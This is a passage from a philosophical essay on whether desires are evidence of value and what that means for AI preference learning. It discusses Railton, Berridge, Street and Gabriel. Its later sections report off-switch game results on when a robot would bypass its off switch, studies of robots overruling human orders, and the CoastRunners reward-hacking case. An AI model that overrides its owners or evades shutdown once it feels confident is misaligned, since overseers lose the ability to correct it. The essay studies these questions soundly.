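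Railton discusses advertisements such as photographs of expensive watches worn by attractive, confident people. They give someone a favourable picture of a thing they have never owned and don't need. An advertiser can therefore produce a strong desire that is no evidence of the watch's value. On Railton's account, the buyer has a chance to find this out by comparing the experience of owning the watch with what they expected.

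Addictive drugs can prevent the correction. A. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), models a drug as adding a signal of its own to the prediction error. Call the size of this signal D. In a simplified version of his model, the error after each use is the larger of two numbers:

experienced value − expected value + D, or D

Suppose a drug also has an expected value of 10 and an experienced value of 2, and D is 4. The first number is 2 − 10 + 4 = −4, and the second is 4, so the error is 4. With a learning rate of one half, the expectation rises from 10 to 12, then to 14 and 16, even though the experienced value remains 2.

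The second number makes the increase unlimited. If the drug only added 4 to the error, the expectation would fall from 10 to 8, then to 7, and settle at 6. The user would always overvalue the drug by 4, but her desire would still respond to how good the experience was. In Redish's model, the error can never be smaller than D, so no experience, however bad, can lower the expectation.

An animal that already expects a reward when it hears a tone normally learns little about a light that accompanies the tone, because the reward is no surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. If cocaine always produces a positive error, as Redish's model holds, an animal given cocaine as the reward should learn about the light anyway. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with rats in 2007 and found blocking with cocaine too. So the model as it stands is probably wrong about cocaine, but it shows how an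 otherwise sound learning process could make a desire stronger the less that strength was warranted.

### Wanting without liking

The drug user in Redish's account overestimates the drug's value. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks that addicts can crave a drug without expecting to enjoy it at all, because the brain produces wanting (the pull towards a thing) and liking (the pleasure it gives) by partly separate processes.

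He and his colleagues measure wanting by how hard an animal works for something or how readily it approaches. They measure liking by putting a solution in a rat's mouth and filming its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, and human babies react in much the same way.

In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson studied rats after a neurotoxin had destroyed nearly all the dopamine in a brain region called the striatum. Many scientists then believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger, was responsible for pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. But they still licked their lips as much as normal rats did when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths.

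In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues did the reverse, using mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. The mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than ordinary mice and stopped less often on the way, but their facial reactions showed no more liking for sugar. If facial reactions are a fair measure of enjoyment, the two experiments together are good evidence that dopamine affects how much rodents pursue food but not how much they enjoy the taste.

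A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge is harder to reconcile with Railton's account, because the rats' wanting changed without any feedback. The rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea, and they came to avoid the lever. The experimenters then gave them injections that made their bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salt while they needed it and their only memories of it were bad. Wants can evidently come into line with needs without disappointment or satisfaction. The rats' new desire was good evidence of what they needed, even though no outcome had ever confirmed it.

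The same independence from experience can be harmful. In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used a laser to stimulate the central amygdala, another part of the brain, whenever a rat approached or touched a rod that gave it an electric shock. The rats kept returning to the rod and shocked themselves repeatedly. They were drawn to the rod itself and were not just putting up with the shocks to get the stimulation. This fits Berridge's view that wanting can fix on an object that gives only pain.

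It is less clear how far the separation holds in people. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) played music to 27 volunteers in separate sessions, after giving them a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that interferes with it, or a placebo. The volunteers enjoyed the music more and offered more money for it on the first drug, and enjoyed it less and offered less on the second. This result counts against the claim that dopamine *never* affects pleasure, though enjoying music may depend on expectation in a way that tasting sugar does not.

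Terry Robinson and Berridge reviewed three decades of this research in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025). They argue that drugs make some users' dopamine systems lastingly oversensitive, so those users want the drug more without liking it more. They compare their theory with rivals that explain addiction mainly as habit, a failure of self-control or an escape from withdrawal, and conclude that theirs has held up well. But they are assessing their own theory, and the rivals may each be right about some addicts.

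Philosophers have disputed what the findings mean for desire. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book on the explanation of action, Peter Carruthers says he thinks that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions, and that philosophers often confuse desires that involve feeling with goals, which are a different kind of state. If he is right, a person may pursue a goal for years with little feeling about it, and Railton's definition covers only some of what people ordinarily call wanting.

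Railton uses Berridge's distinction to support his account. Normally, he says, the favourable feeling controls the striving. Experimenters have kept dogs' stomachs full through a feeding tube and found that the dogs still wanted to eat when they saw food. Railton takes this to show that they wanted to eat because they liked eating, rather than because they lacked food. In addiction, the feeling no longer controls the striving. So an addict who no longer sees anything attractive in the drug doesn't have a complete desire for it, and is in this respect like the man with the radios. This protects the claim that desires are evidence, but it doesn't help an observer who sees only how hard the addict tries to get the drug.

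### When experience should make desires reliable

If Railton is right about how correction works, desires should be more reliable in some circumstances than in others. The arithmetic of the restaurant shows what those circumstances are. (The figures below are also invented.)

A person needs repeated trials to correct a desire through experience. With a learning rate of one half, an initial error of 8 falls to 4 after one trial and to 1 after three. People choose lunch thousands of times and a career once or twice, so experience has corrected a middle-aged man's desire for soup far more than a student's desire to be a surgeon. Railton's own example is an undergraduate who thinks he is cut out for mathematics, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. He could learn this only because the university let him try both.

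People also stop trying things that disappoint them. Suppose oysters would be worth 8 to someone on average, and she expects 5. Her first oyster is bad and worth −3, so her expectation falls to 1. If soup reliably gives her 4, she will order soup from then on and never learn that she would have liked oysters more. If she had expected too much of oysters, she would have kept ordering them until she found out. Jerker Denrell and James March described this asymmetry in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Experience therefore corrects excessive desires better than missing ones. If someone still wants oysters after eating them often, that is good evidence that they are good for her, but if she doesn't want them, the reason may be one bad experience.

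**Prompt feedback** matters because people have to connect a result with its cause. A cigarette may be worth 3 to a smoker in the minutes after she lights it and −10 decades later. Her expectation will settle near 3, although the cigarette is worth −7 to her overall. People can draw the wrong lesson even from quick results. Lonnie learned to want 7-Up, but only luck kept him from concluding that he needed a drink in a green bottle. Railton points out that this kind of learning depends on which categories the learner can recognise, and that those categories may leave out the features that matter.

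Finally, **the chooser must bear the consequences**. If playing loud music is worth 4 to a man and −9 to his neighbour, the man will learn from experience that it is worth 4. Railton, again following Hume, thinks that sympathy can supply some of the missing feedback, because we feel some of the unease that we cause others. A man who felt a third of his neighbour's annoyance would find the music worth only 1. He would still want to play it, and he could not learn from his own experience that he felt too little of the annoyance.

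Experience has had many chances to correct a desire that meets all these conditions, so the desire should be strong evidence that its object is good for the person. A desire should be much weaker evidence when its object is untried and the results come late or fall on others. We cannot judge from these conditions how strong the evidence is in any particular case. For that we would need data on how people's lives go after they get what they want.

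### Does experience correct only desires for means?

Richard Yetter Chappell (not the Chappell who reviewed Oddie's book) raised a difficulty for an earlier version of the theory. Suppose a woman wants to try an exotic fruit because she expects a new and pleasant taste. If the fruit is tasteless, she stops wanting it. He argues that she really wanted the taste, and wanted the fruit only as a means to it. If so, experience corrected her view of the means but did not change what she ultimately wanted.

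Chappell, in *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), distinguishes five ways in which her desire and her expectation might be related.

| Kind of desire | What she wants | If the fruit is tasteless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental | A pleasant taste, from any source | The fruit has failed as a means |
| Pure ultimate | The fruit, with no further expectation | She has what she wanted |
| Conjunctive | To eat this fruit and for it to taste good | Her desire is frustrated |
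| Conditional | The fruit, on condition that it tastes good | Her desire is cancelled, not frustrated |
| Contingent | The fruit for its own sake | She has what she wanted, but she stops wanting it |

A pure ultimate desire involves no expectation that experience could show to be wrong, so Railton's account doesn't cover it. Chappell allows that such desires may be something theorists invented. He thinks Railton's best option is to appeal to contingent ultimate desires, in which a person wants something for its own sake, but the desire depends causally on how things go with her other desires and aversions. This fits the fact that people's ultimate ends change over time.

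However, contingent desires can change for bad reasons. In Chappell's example, someone who loves ice cream keeps getting a painful headache from the cold and comes to dislike ice cream for its own sake. The dislike persists after she learns to eat it without getting the headache. Experience has changed what she ultimately wants but made her desires less accurate, since nothing is wrong with the ice cream. To show that feedback corrects ultimate desires and doesn't merely change them, Railton needs the bad results to come from the thing itself, not from something that happened to accompany it.

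In the 2017 essay he says that the lawyer's desire to be a partner was intrinsic, and that she learned directly what that life was like by living it. Her disappointment was with the life itself rather than with something unpleasant on the way to it. This is a plausible description of many people who get what they always wanted, although, as we saw, she can also be described as having been wrong about the means. Railton claims only that learning is possible in such core cases. He thinks it can extend to more abstract or impersonal desires, provided that the person can detect, at least indirectly, a discrepancy between what she imagined and what she brought about. A man who wants his grandchildren to prosper after his death will never be able to detect one. If his desire is evidence of value, it must be for some reason other than feedback from its outcome.

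### Tuned to the good, or to reward?

Feedback adjusts a person's desires to fit what feels satisfactory. Natural selection shaped what feels satisfactory by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. A critic can therefore accept everything Railton says about learning and still deny that what people learn to want is good.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) turns this thought into an argument against the kind of realism Oddie defends. Ancestors who cared about their children left more descendants than those who didn't, which helps explain why almost everyone now thinks it good to care for children. A realist has to explain how selection's influence on our attitudes is related to the facts about value. If the two are unrelated, selection could have left our attitudes mostly right only by a remarkable coincidence. The realist could instead say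 that selection favoured ancestors who could detect what was truly valuable. But that is a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a simpler and better explanation. People who valued their children looked after them, and so had more surviving descendants, whether or not children have any value.

Street's argument offers what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater, because it suggests that we would want to care for children whether or not they had any value.

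This is a serious problem for Oddie, but less so for Railton, who says that the value he is describing is human value and exists only because humans do. If our ancestors had evolved to thrive on different food and different company, different things would be good for us, and our wants would have changed to match, so there is no coincidence to explain. But on this view, even reliable desires are evidence only of what suits creatures like us, not of what would be good whether or not such creatures existed.

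Railton also argues that reproductive success is a broader standard than it sounds. To raise children who would have children of their own, humans needed lives that were psychologically bearable, motivating and social. According to the reader's summary of the 2012 address, he thinks desire is good at aiming at the things that mattered in our evolution, just as perception is good at detecting the truths that mattered. But he acknowledges that most human evolution took place in conditions unlike today's, so what drives us now may not be what would please us most. For example, the taste of refined sugar rewards people immediately and reliably, and Railton notes that they keep eating more of it even in societies that know it is a health hazard. A thirsty person's desire for water is therefore probably better evidence of value than anyone's desire for a third dessert.

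Even if our surroundings had never changed, experience would fail to correct some desires. Imagine a man whose friends despise him and hide it perfectly. He enjoys their company every week, so he has had repeated trials and prompt feedback, and he bears the consequences himself. His desire to see them grows stronger. A fully informed version of him might well want him to find other friends, but nothing he experiences will teach him to want that. Railton's mechanism covers only interests whose frustration has some unsatisfactory effect on the person, however indirect, while his definition of a person's good covers whatever their fully informed self would want for them, which may include not being deceived. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter to how well a life goes can deny that the man is any worse off, but anyone who rejects that view has to accept that a person can lack something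 good without their experience ever showing it.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Michael Dale and Bradford Saad argue that debunking arguments of this kind affect both which values designers should want an AI system to serve and how they might get it to serve them. If some human values merely reflect selection pressures, a system that faithfully adopts our values will adopt those too. Designers can't remove every value that has an evolutionary explanation, because they would have none left with which to judge the result. Dale and Saad favour an approach modelled on a parliament, in which rival views about value share influence over what the system does. This could let both Street's argument and Railton's reply influence the system before anyone had settled which was right.

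## Whether this justifies learning from preferences

Oddie and Railton both describe how people can learn about value from their own desires. In preference learning, a developer's system learns from other people's desires, and the data show only what those people chose. The simplest argument from the philosophers' claims to preference learning is:

1. Desires are evidence of value.
2. Choices are evidence of desires.
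3. A learner may use any evidence it has.
4. So a learner may estimate value from choices.

Oddie and Railton defend different versions of the first premise. Oddie's is about value that doesn't depend on anyone's mind, while Railton's is about what is good *for a particular person*. If a woman has learned that she sleeps better without coffee, her choices are good evidence of what suits her but weaker evidence of what suits her brother. On Railton's version, then, her choices support conclusions about other people only to the extent that they resemble her.

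The second premise is too weak, because A can be evidence of B, and B evidence of C, without A being evidence of C. Suppose there are 100 good options and 100 bad ones, and a man wants 80 of the good ones and 40 of the bad ones. A shopping app records only what he buys after midnight, which is 20 of the good things he wants and 30 of the bad things he wants. Every purchase proves that he wanted the thing, and his wanting a thing raises the probability that it is good from 0.5 to 0.67. But only 20 of his 50 purchases are good, so a purchase lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4. The argument works only if the desires that the learner sees people act on are reliable too.

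The third premise is plausible if "use" means taking the evidence into account along with everything else the learner knows, including any defeaters. (It is less plausible as a claim about what a learner may look at. Someone's diary is excellent evidence of her desires.)

The conclusion concerns only *estimating* value, but developers go on to train a system to raise the estimate. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mentions an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The agent scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. A high score may be good evidence that a human player is racing well, but it was no evidence of this once a system had searched for whatever scored highest. Estimates based on people's choices could fail in the same way.

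Gabriel also thinks that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, since they could be mistaken. This is a good objection to *deducing* values from choices, but the numbered argument treats choices as evidence, and people who are sometimes mistaken can still provide evidence. Gabriel is right, though, that choices alone can't establish the argument's first premise. Developers who rely on that premise are making a philosophical assumption, even if they don't state it.

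### Three things a choice might show

Suppose a man spends every afternoon counting the blades of grass in a field. What could a learner conclude from this?

A machine that learns from preferences might conclude only that the man prefers counting grass to the other things he could be doing. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine makes a mistake if the man is really a botanist who finds the counting tedious and wants the data, but if he does want to count grass, it has nothing further to get wrong.

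On the constitutive reading, the learner can also conclude that counting grass is good for the man, because getting what he wants is what makes his life go well. The learner can still be wrong about what he wants or, if the theory appeals to the desires he would have with full information, about what those would be. For example, he may count grass because he wrongly believes that someone will pay him. But if he would still want to count grass after learning all the facts, then doing it makes his life go better.

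On the evidential reading, the learner can be right that a man wants to count grass, and that he would still want to if he knew everything, and still be wrong that counting grass is worth doing. His desire is some evidence that counting grass has value, but other evidence could undercut or outweigh it.

Economists often use preference satisfaction to measure welfare without choosing between the last two readings. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a tradition that treats satisfying people's preferences as a suitable "proxy" for their welfare, and reports the criticism that misinformed preferences make this proxy unreliable. A proxy is a kind of evidence, so the criticism makes sense only if welfare is something other than satisfying those preferences.

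A developer could fit the same reward model to the same choices on any of these readings, but how we should judge the model depends on the reading. On Russell's proposal, it should predict what people prefer in new cases. On the evidential reading, a model could predict those preferences perfectly and still be a bad guide to value, and we would have to look at something besides preferences to find this out.

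Researchers seldom say which reading they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not identify particular groups of people whose values a system should follow.

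The reviewers started from four influential papers, all connected with training systems on human preferences or feedback, and looked for papers up to 2024 that cited them. This sample was bound to include many papers about preferences, so the 82% describes one line of research rather than everyone who works on AI and values. The 79% is also unreliable, because the two reviewers who read each paper agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined value. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 means they always agree.

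Researchers who only want to satisfy preferences may not need a theory of value, so they aren't necessarily confused if their paper leaves values undefined. In one of the four starting papers, Long Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure aligned a language model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. It would be a mistake to claim that a system trained this way has learned what is good.

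### Preferentism and its critics

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach *preferentist*. They describe it as a cluster of four theses, of which most work on alignment assumes at least two:

- People act, at least roughly, so as to get as much as possible of what they prefer, and a single numerical scale can represent those preferences.
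- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and developers should design AI systems to this standard.
- A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as it can.
- A system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

One of their objections is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. A woman who turns down a job at a tobacco company prefers her present job, but a ranking of the two jobs leaves out her reason. A learner that knew her reason could guess what she would think of a job at a casino.

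Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences mix people's values with everything else that affects their behaviour, such as addiction, fads and social pressure. If someone puts his career ahead of his relationships, the record of his choices looks the same whether he is ambitious or giving in to his parents. Economists and philosophers have proposed repairs, such as ignoring choices made under addiction or asking what people would prefer with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair depends on a judgment from outside the theory. A list of preferences doesn't show which conditions distort them or how much information is enough.

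This is a serious problem if preferences are supposed to be the foundation of all value, but much less serious if they are evidence of value, because interpreting evidence generally requires outside knowledge. Nobody can tell from a thermometer's reading alone that the thermometer was hanging in the sun. But collecting more preferences of the same kind won't supply that outside knowledge.

Edelman and colleagues argue that we need some view about value even to decide what to ask. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, we could ask whether she would keep a promise under pressure, or tell the truth when a lie would be kinder. We would think of these questions only if we already had some idea of what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues want systems to use "thick" models of value, which represent what people care about and why, and which separate values from cravings and passing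 tastes. For example, an assistant might establish that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical.

### From someone else's desire to value

If desires are appearances of value, then Huemer's principle implies that my wanting a pear gives me some justification for thinking it would be good to have. But the principle applies only to the person who has the appearance. If the pear looks ripe to you, and all I see is that you reached for it, then I have only a fact about you. To conclude that the pear is ripe, I need some reason to think that you tend to reach for ripe pears.

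Radiowoman's desire for every radio to be on came from a demon. An observer who has never heard of the demon doesn't get any justification from how the radios seem to her. He may have some reason to think it is good for the radios to be on, if he knows that people's desires are usually reliable and has no grounds for thinking she is unusual. But that reason comes from what he knows about people in general, so it doesn't depend on whether Huemer is right about her.

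Oddie gives the observer little reason to think that desires are usually reliable. His argument that desires are appearances gives none, since he allows that appearances of value might never be accurate. His realism helps a little, because if a thing's goodness is among the causes of an accurate desire for it, then desires *can* carry information about value. But this doesn't show how many desires are accurate, which is what the observer needs to know.

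A human observer has a further reason to treat other people's desires as evidence. She already gives her own desires some weight, and if Oddie is right, she has little other evidence of value. Other people have similar bodies and upbringings, so it would be arbitrary for her to trust her own desires and give theirs no weight. A program with no desires can't reason this way, but its developers could make the argument on its behalf and choose its starting assumptions accordingly.

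Railton's theory is more useful to an observer because it is about when desires are reliable. A learner can often tell from outside whether a man has ordered the soup many times and whether he bore the consequences. This supports conclusions about what is good for him. The weak point is the evidence for the mechanism, which is largely an evolutionary argument that critics such as Street would use against the theory.

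Relying on other people's desires is in some ways like relying on what they say. Philosophers disagree about why we may believe what people tell us. David Hume thought we need evidence from experience that their reports are usually true. Thomas Reid thought we may believe them unless we have a reason not to. Applied to desires, Hume's view would give them no weight until experience had shown that they are usually a good guide to value, while Reid's would let us trust them from the start unless we had a reason for doubt.

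But there is an important difference. Someone who tells me that the bridge is closed means me to believe her, takes some responsibility for being right, and can explain how she knows. A man who buys a lottery ticket isn't telling anybody anything. He hasn't vouched for lottery tickets, so we have one less reason to trust his choice as a guide, though we also have less reason to suspect him of trying to mislead us. His purchase is more like a footprint than a report. (A paid rater who marks one of two answers as better comes closer to giving testimony, although it is a further question what her mark expresses.)

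Railton's view of trust is close to Reid's. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he points out that an infant has to rely on her eyes and memory before she has any evidence that they are reliable, since she would need them to collect the evidence. She also has to rely on the people around her, because if she trusted nobody until she had evidence that they were reliable, she would miss the experiences that could provide it. So she starts by trusting, and learns from her mistakes whom to trust and how much.

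A learner could start by trusting desires in the same way, but it needs to be able to discover its mistakes, as an infant who expects a biscuit in the tin can by opening it. Suppose one hypothesis is that people want 80% of good options and 40% of bad ones, and another is that they want 60% of each, which would make desires worthless as evidence. If half of all options are good, people want 60% of all options under both hypotheses. The learner could then record a million desires, each for a different option, without learning which hypothesis is true. Knowing whether different people want the same options would help, since reliable desires should tend to agree, but people who have seen the same advertisement will also agree.

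Now suppose the learner has independent evidence about the value of twenty options, perhaps from following people's health and happiness for several years. People had wanted eight of the ten good options and four of the ten bad ones. If the hypotheses were equally likely initially, the odds are now about 5.6 to 1 that desires are reliable. So starting with trust in desires is reasonable for a learner that will sometimes get checks like these, but that trust remains an assumption for a learner that only ever sees more choices.

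### Railton on machines that learn ethics

Railton thinks that desires are evidence of value, but he doesn't favour training machines on people's preferences. He suggests that machines should acquire ethics as children do, by learning to predict and work with other people, and children don't simply align themselves with the preferences of the adults around them.

In a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, Railton gives the example of a substitute teacher. If she tells a class of young children to raise their hands before speaking, they will do it. If she tells them to jab the next child with a pencil when they want to speak, they will refuse and say that it would hurt the other child. Railton thinks they can tell the two instructions apart because they have learned, mostly without explicit instruction, what harms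 people and what people intend.

Railton also thinks that people's moral verdicts have more structure than a record of preferences shows. About 80% of the students he has asked over the years say that you should divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one, but about 75% say that you shouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. To test whether people simply recoil from using their own muscles to kill someone, he added two cases. In Beckon, you gesture to a man who can't see the trolley, so that he steps in front of it and his body saves the five. In Wave, you wave the five off the track, but another man sees you, steps the same way and is killed. Most students say that you shouldn't beckon but should wave, although neither involves pushing.

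Railton then asked the students how they would feel about a roommate who had done each of these things. Most would trust the roommate less for pushing the man off the footbridge or for beckoning, but not for diverting the trolley or waving. He concludes that students judge an act partly by asking what sort of person would do it. These were classroom polls rather than controlled experiments, and he calls them only suggestive. If he is right, a learner that fitted only the verdicts might reproduce them and still go wrong in a new case, because it hadn't learned what the verdicts depended on.

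Railton's ideal machine would take people's preferences into account but sometimes resist them. He imagines a system that looks after an elderly man and notices a problem with one of his vital signs. The man doesn't want the doctor to know. Railton hopes the system would consider whether keeping quiet was in the man's best interest, rather than simply adopting his preference.

This isn't yet a training method, and Railton says he has no expertise in how artificial ethical learning might proceed. The comparison with children also has a gap, because a machine might learn exactly what hurts people in order to predict them, without giving their pain any weight in its decisions. Railton hopes that understanding people and caring about them are connected, and points to research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes. But he admits that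 some manipulative people are intelligent and successful. He replies that such people exploit communities of inquiry and could not build one, which is a weaker claim than that understanding people leads to caring about them.

### Reasons that don't depend on reliability

We often have reason to heed what someone wants even if her desires are a poor guide to value. Suppose a woman wants to spend her savings on a boat, and her friends have excellent evidence that she will regret it. They can warn her, but they have no right to hide her chequebook, because the money is hers.

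Respect for people's authority over their own lives is therefore a separate reason to give weight to their desires, apart from what those desires show about value, and different considerations can defeat it. A smoker's withdrawal makes her desire to smoke weaker evidence that smoking is valuable, but she may still be entitled to smoke. In other cases, respect for authority gives a desire less weight than it might have as evidence. Gabriel notes that people have preferences about other people's sexuality and private behaviour. Even when these preferences are strong and widespread, they don't give people authority over others' private lives.

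This makes authority a good reason for an assistant to do what its user asks, within limits, but a poor reason for much of preference learning. An annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question about his medication has no authority over the stranger's life. Her comparison can matter only if she is likely to be right or if she in some way represents other people, which is one of the roles Coyne describes.

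Gabriel looks for fair principles. He considers six things that a system might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values. He finds the first five inadequate on their own. Following instructions literally can go badly, as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A fully informed person can still want to hurt people. Even a system that served my real interests might steal for me. So he thinks systems should follow moral principles, which can leave room for people's wishes and interests while setting limits on them.

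Gabriel thinks the task is to find moral principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection as fair, rather than to discover the true ones. On this view, what people want matters because they will have to live with the system, whether or not they are good judges of value. But everyone who takes part might share a mistake. Gabriel counts it as an advantage of principles that they can cover animals and people not yet born, but neither group can endorse anything. To decide what we owe them, we need some way of finding out what is good for them, and agreement among ourselves doesn't provide it.

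Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow the norms of their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standard of a good assistant. Roles already determine how much a desire counts. A pharmacist, unlike a waiter, doesn't hand over whatever the customer wants. Li adds that priorities differ between hospital roles, as nurses may emphasise care for the whole patient while physicians emphasise diagnosis. A system trained on their pooled preferences could lose these differences.

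This explains why a preference should count for more in a restaurant than in a pharmacy. No amount of data about how strong preferences are would show this. But norms can be bad too. People once thought that a good doctor should keep a fatal diagnosis from the patient, and that norm was wrong partly because many patients wanted to know. So even if systems should follow norms, desires can be evidence about which norms to have.

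### How long desires keep their weight

If a person's desires matter to a learner only as evidence, they should matter less to its decisions as it gains other evidence. Two models show how quickly this could happen.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that is unsure whether an action would benefit its owner. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to allow the action or switch it off. They prove that if the owner always decides correctly, the robot can never do better than to wait, since she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. If the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than the other options. But if the robot is certain about the action's value, waiting is best only if the owner is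 perfectly rational.

A simplified version shows how uncertainty and reliability trade off. Suppose that the action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and that switching off is worth 0. The robot thinks the action is good with probability p, which is at least one half, and the owner judges correctly with probability r. The expected values are:

acting at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

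waiting = 10pr − 10(1 − p)(1 − r) = 10(p + r − 1)

The difference is 10(r − p), so waiting is better for the robot exactly when the owner's reliability is greater than the robot's confidence. Here are the results for an owner who is right 90% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Gain from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
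| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | −0.9 |

The owner judges equally well in every row. The rows differ only in what the robot has learned, or thinks it has learned, from other sources. An overconfident robot would stop waiting too soon. The calculation also assumes that the owner's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's. If the robot learned about food from her choices, and she has always been wrong about sugar, then it learns very little from her permission to serve a third dessert.

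Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar result with a more realistic model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the problem for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates, and again finds that if she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

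How reliable a person is depends on what the robot is trying to find out. In the original game, the robot aims to satisfy its owner's preferences. A compulsive gambler who always does what he most wants is then perfectly reliable, and the robot should always let him switch it off. Suppose instead that the robot aims at what is good for him, and that he is right only 60% of the time about whether he should stop playing. If the robot is 70% confident that he should stop, it will do better, by its own estimate, to overrule him. A machine will therefore defer less if its designer moves from Russell's proposal to the evidential reading and changes nothing else.

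*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders. The robot can always obey, or it can use the orders to estimate what the person prefers and act on that estimate. If the robot's model of the person is right, the best version of the second policy never does worse on average than always obeying, and the two coincide only when the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that really are best for her. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot takes longer to learn what she wants but eventually gains more from disobeying her.

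In this model, the robot overrules the person because of what it has learned from her earlier orders. It gives less weight to her latest desire, but not to her desires as a whole. This seems less worrying than overruling her because of a medical study, although she may have changed her mind for good reason since those earlier orders.

The result also depends on the robot having the right model. Suppose a robot represents coffee only by its strength and temperature, and its owner, who is pregnant, orders decaf. If a regular coffee is just as hot and closer to the strength she usually likes, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and bring her the regular coffee. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed less than they should, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed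 more, and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience and giving robots models with too many features rather than too few. A robot that uses the simplest method of estimation should almost always follow a person's first order, so they suggest treating disobedience at that point as a sign that its model is probably missing something.

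All of these results concern a person's desires as evidence. If the owner also has a *right* to switch the robot off, she keeps that right even when the robot's confidence in its own judgment exceeds her reliability. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is more likely to be right about it, and further evidence for operating doesn't give the surgeon permission.

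## Inferring desires from choices

A robot that learns from its owner's orders needs a choice model, an assumed rule linking what she wants to the probability of each order she might give. The most common one assumes that people usually pick what they want most and that their mistakes are random.

### The Boltzmann model

The model gives each option a utility, a number for how much the person wants it. The probability that she chooses option c is then

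P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × U) over all the options)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose a diner's utilities are 2 for soup, 1 for pasta and 0 for salad, and β is 1. The exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add to 11.1, so she orders soup 67% of the time, pasta 24% and salad 9%. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics.

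The number β is the rationality parameter. If it is 0, she orders each dish equally often, regardless of what she wants. If it is 3, she orders soup 95% of the time, and that share approaches 100% as β grows.

With two options, the formula simplifies to

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding 100 to both doesn't change them.

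A learner sees the choices and wants the utilities, so it has to solve for the difference:

U(A) − U(B) = ln(odds of choosing A) / β

Suppose a woman opens a social-media feed rather than a book on 73% of evenings. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. With β = 1, the learner infers that the feed is better by about 1 unit.

The table below shows how the inference depends on β. The third column assumes the learner is deciding between two hypotheses, that the feed is better by 1 and that the book is better by 1.

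| β | How often someone picks an option that is better by 1 | Seeing her open the feed once multiplies the odds by | Difference inferred from 73% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 0.5 |

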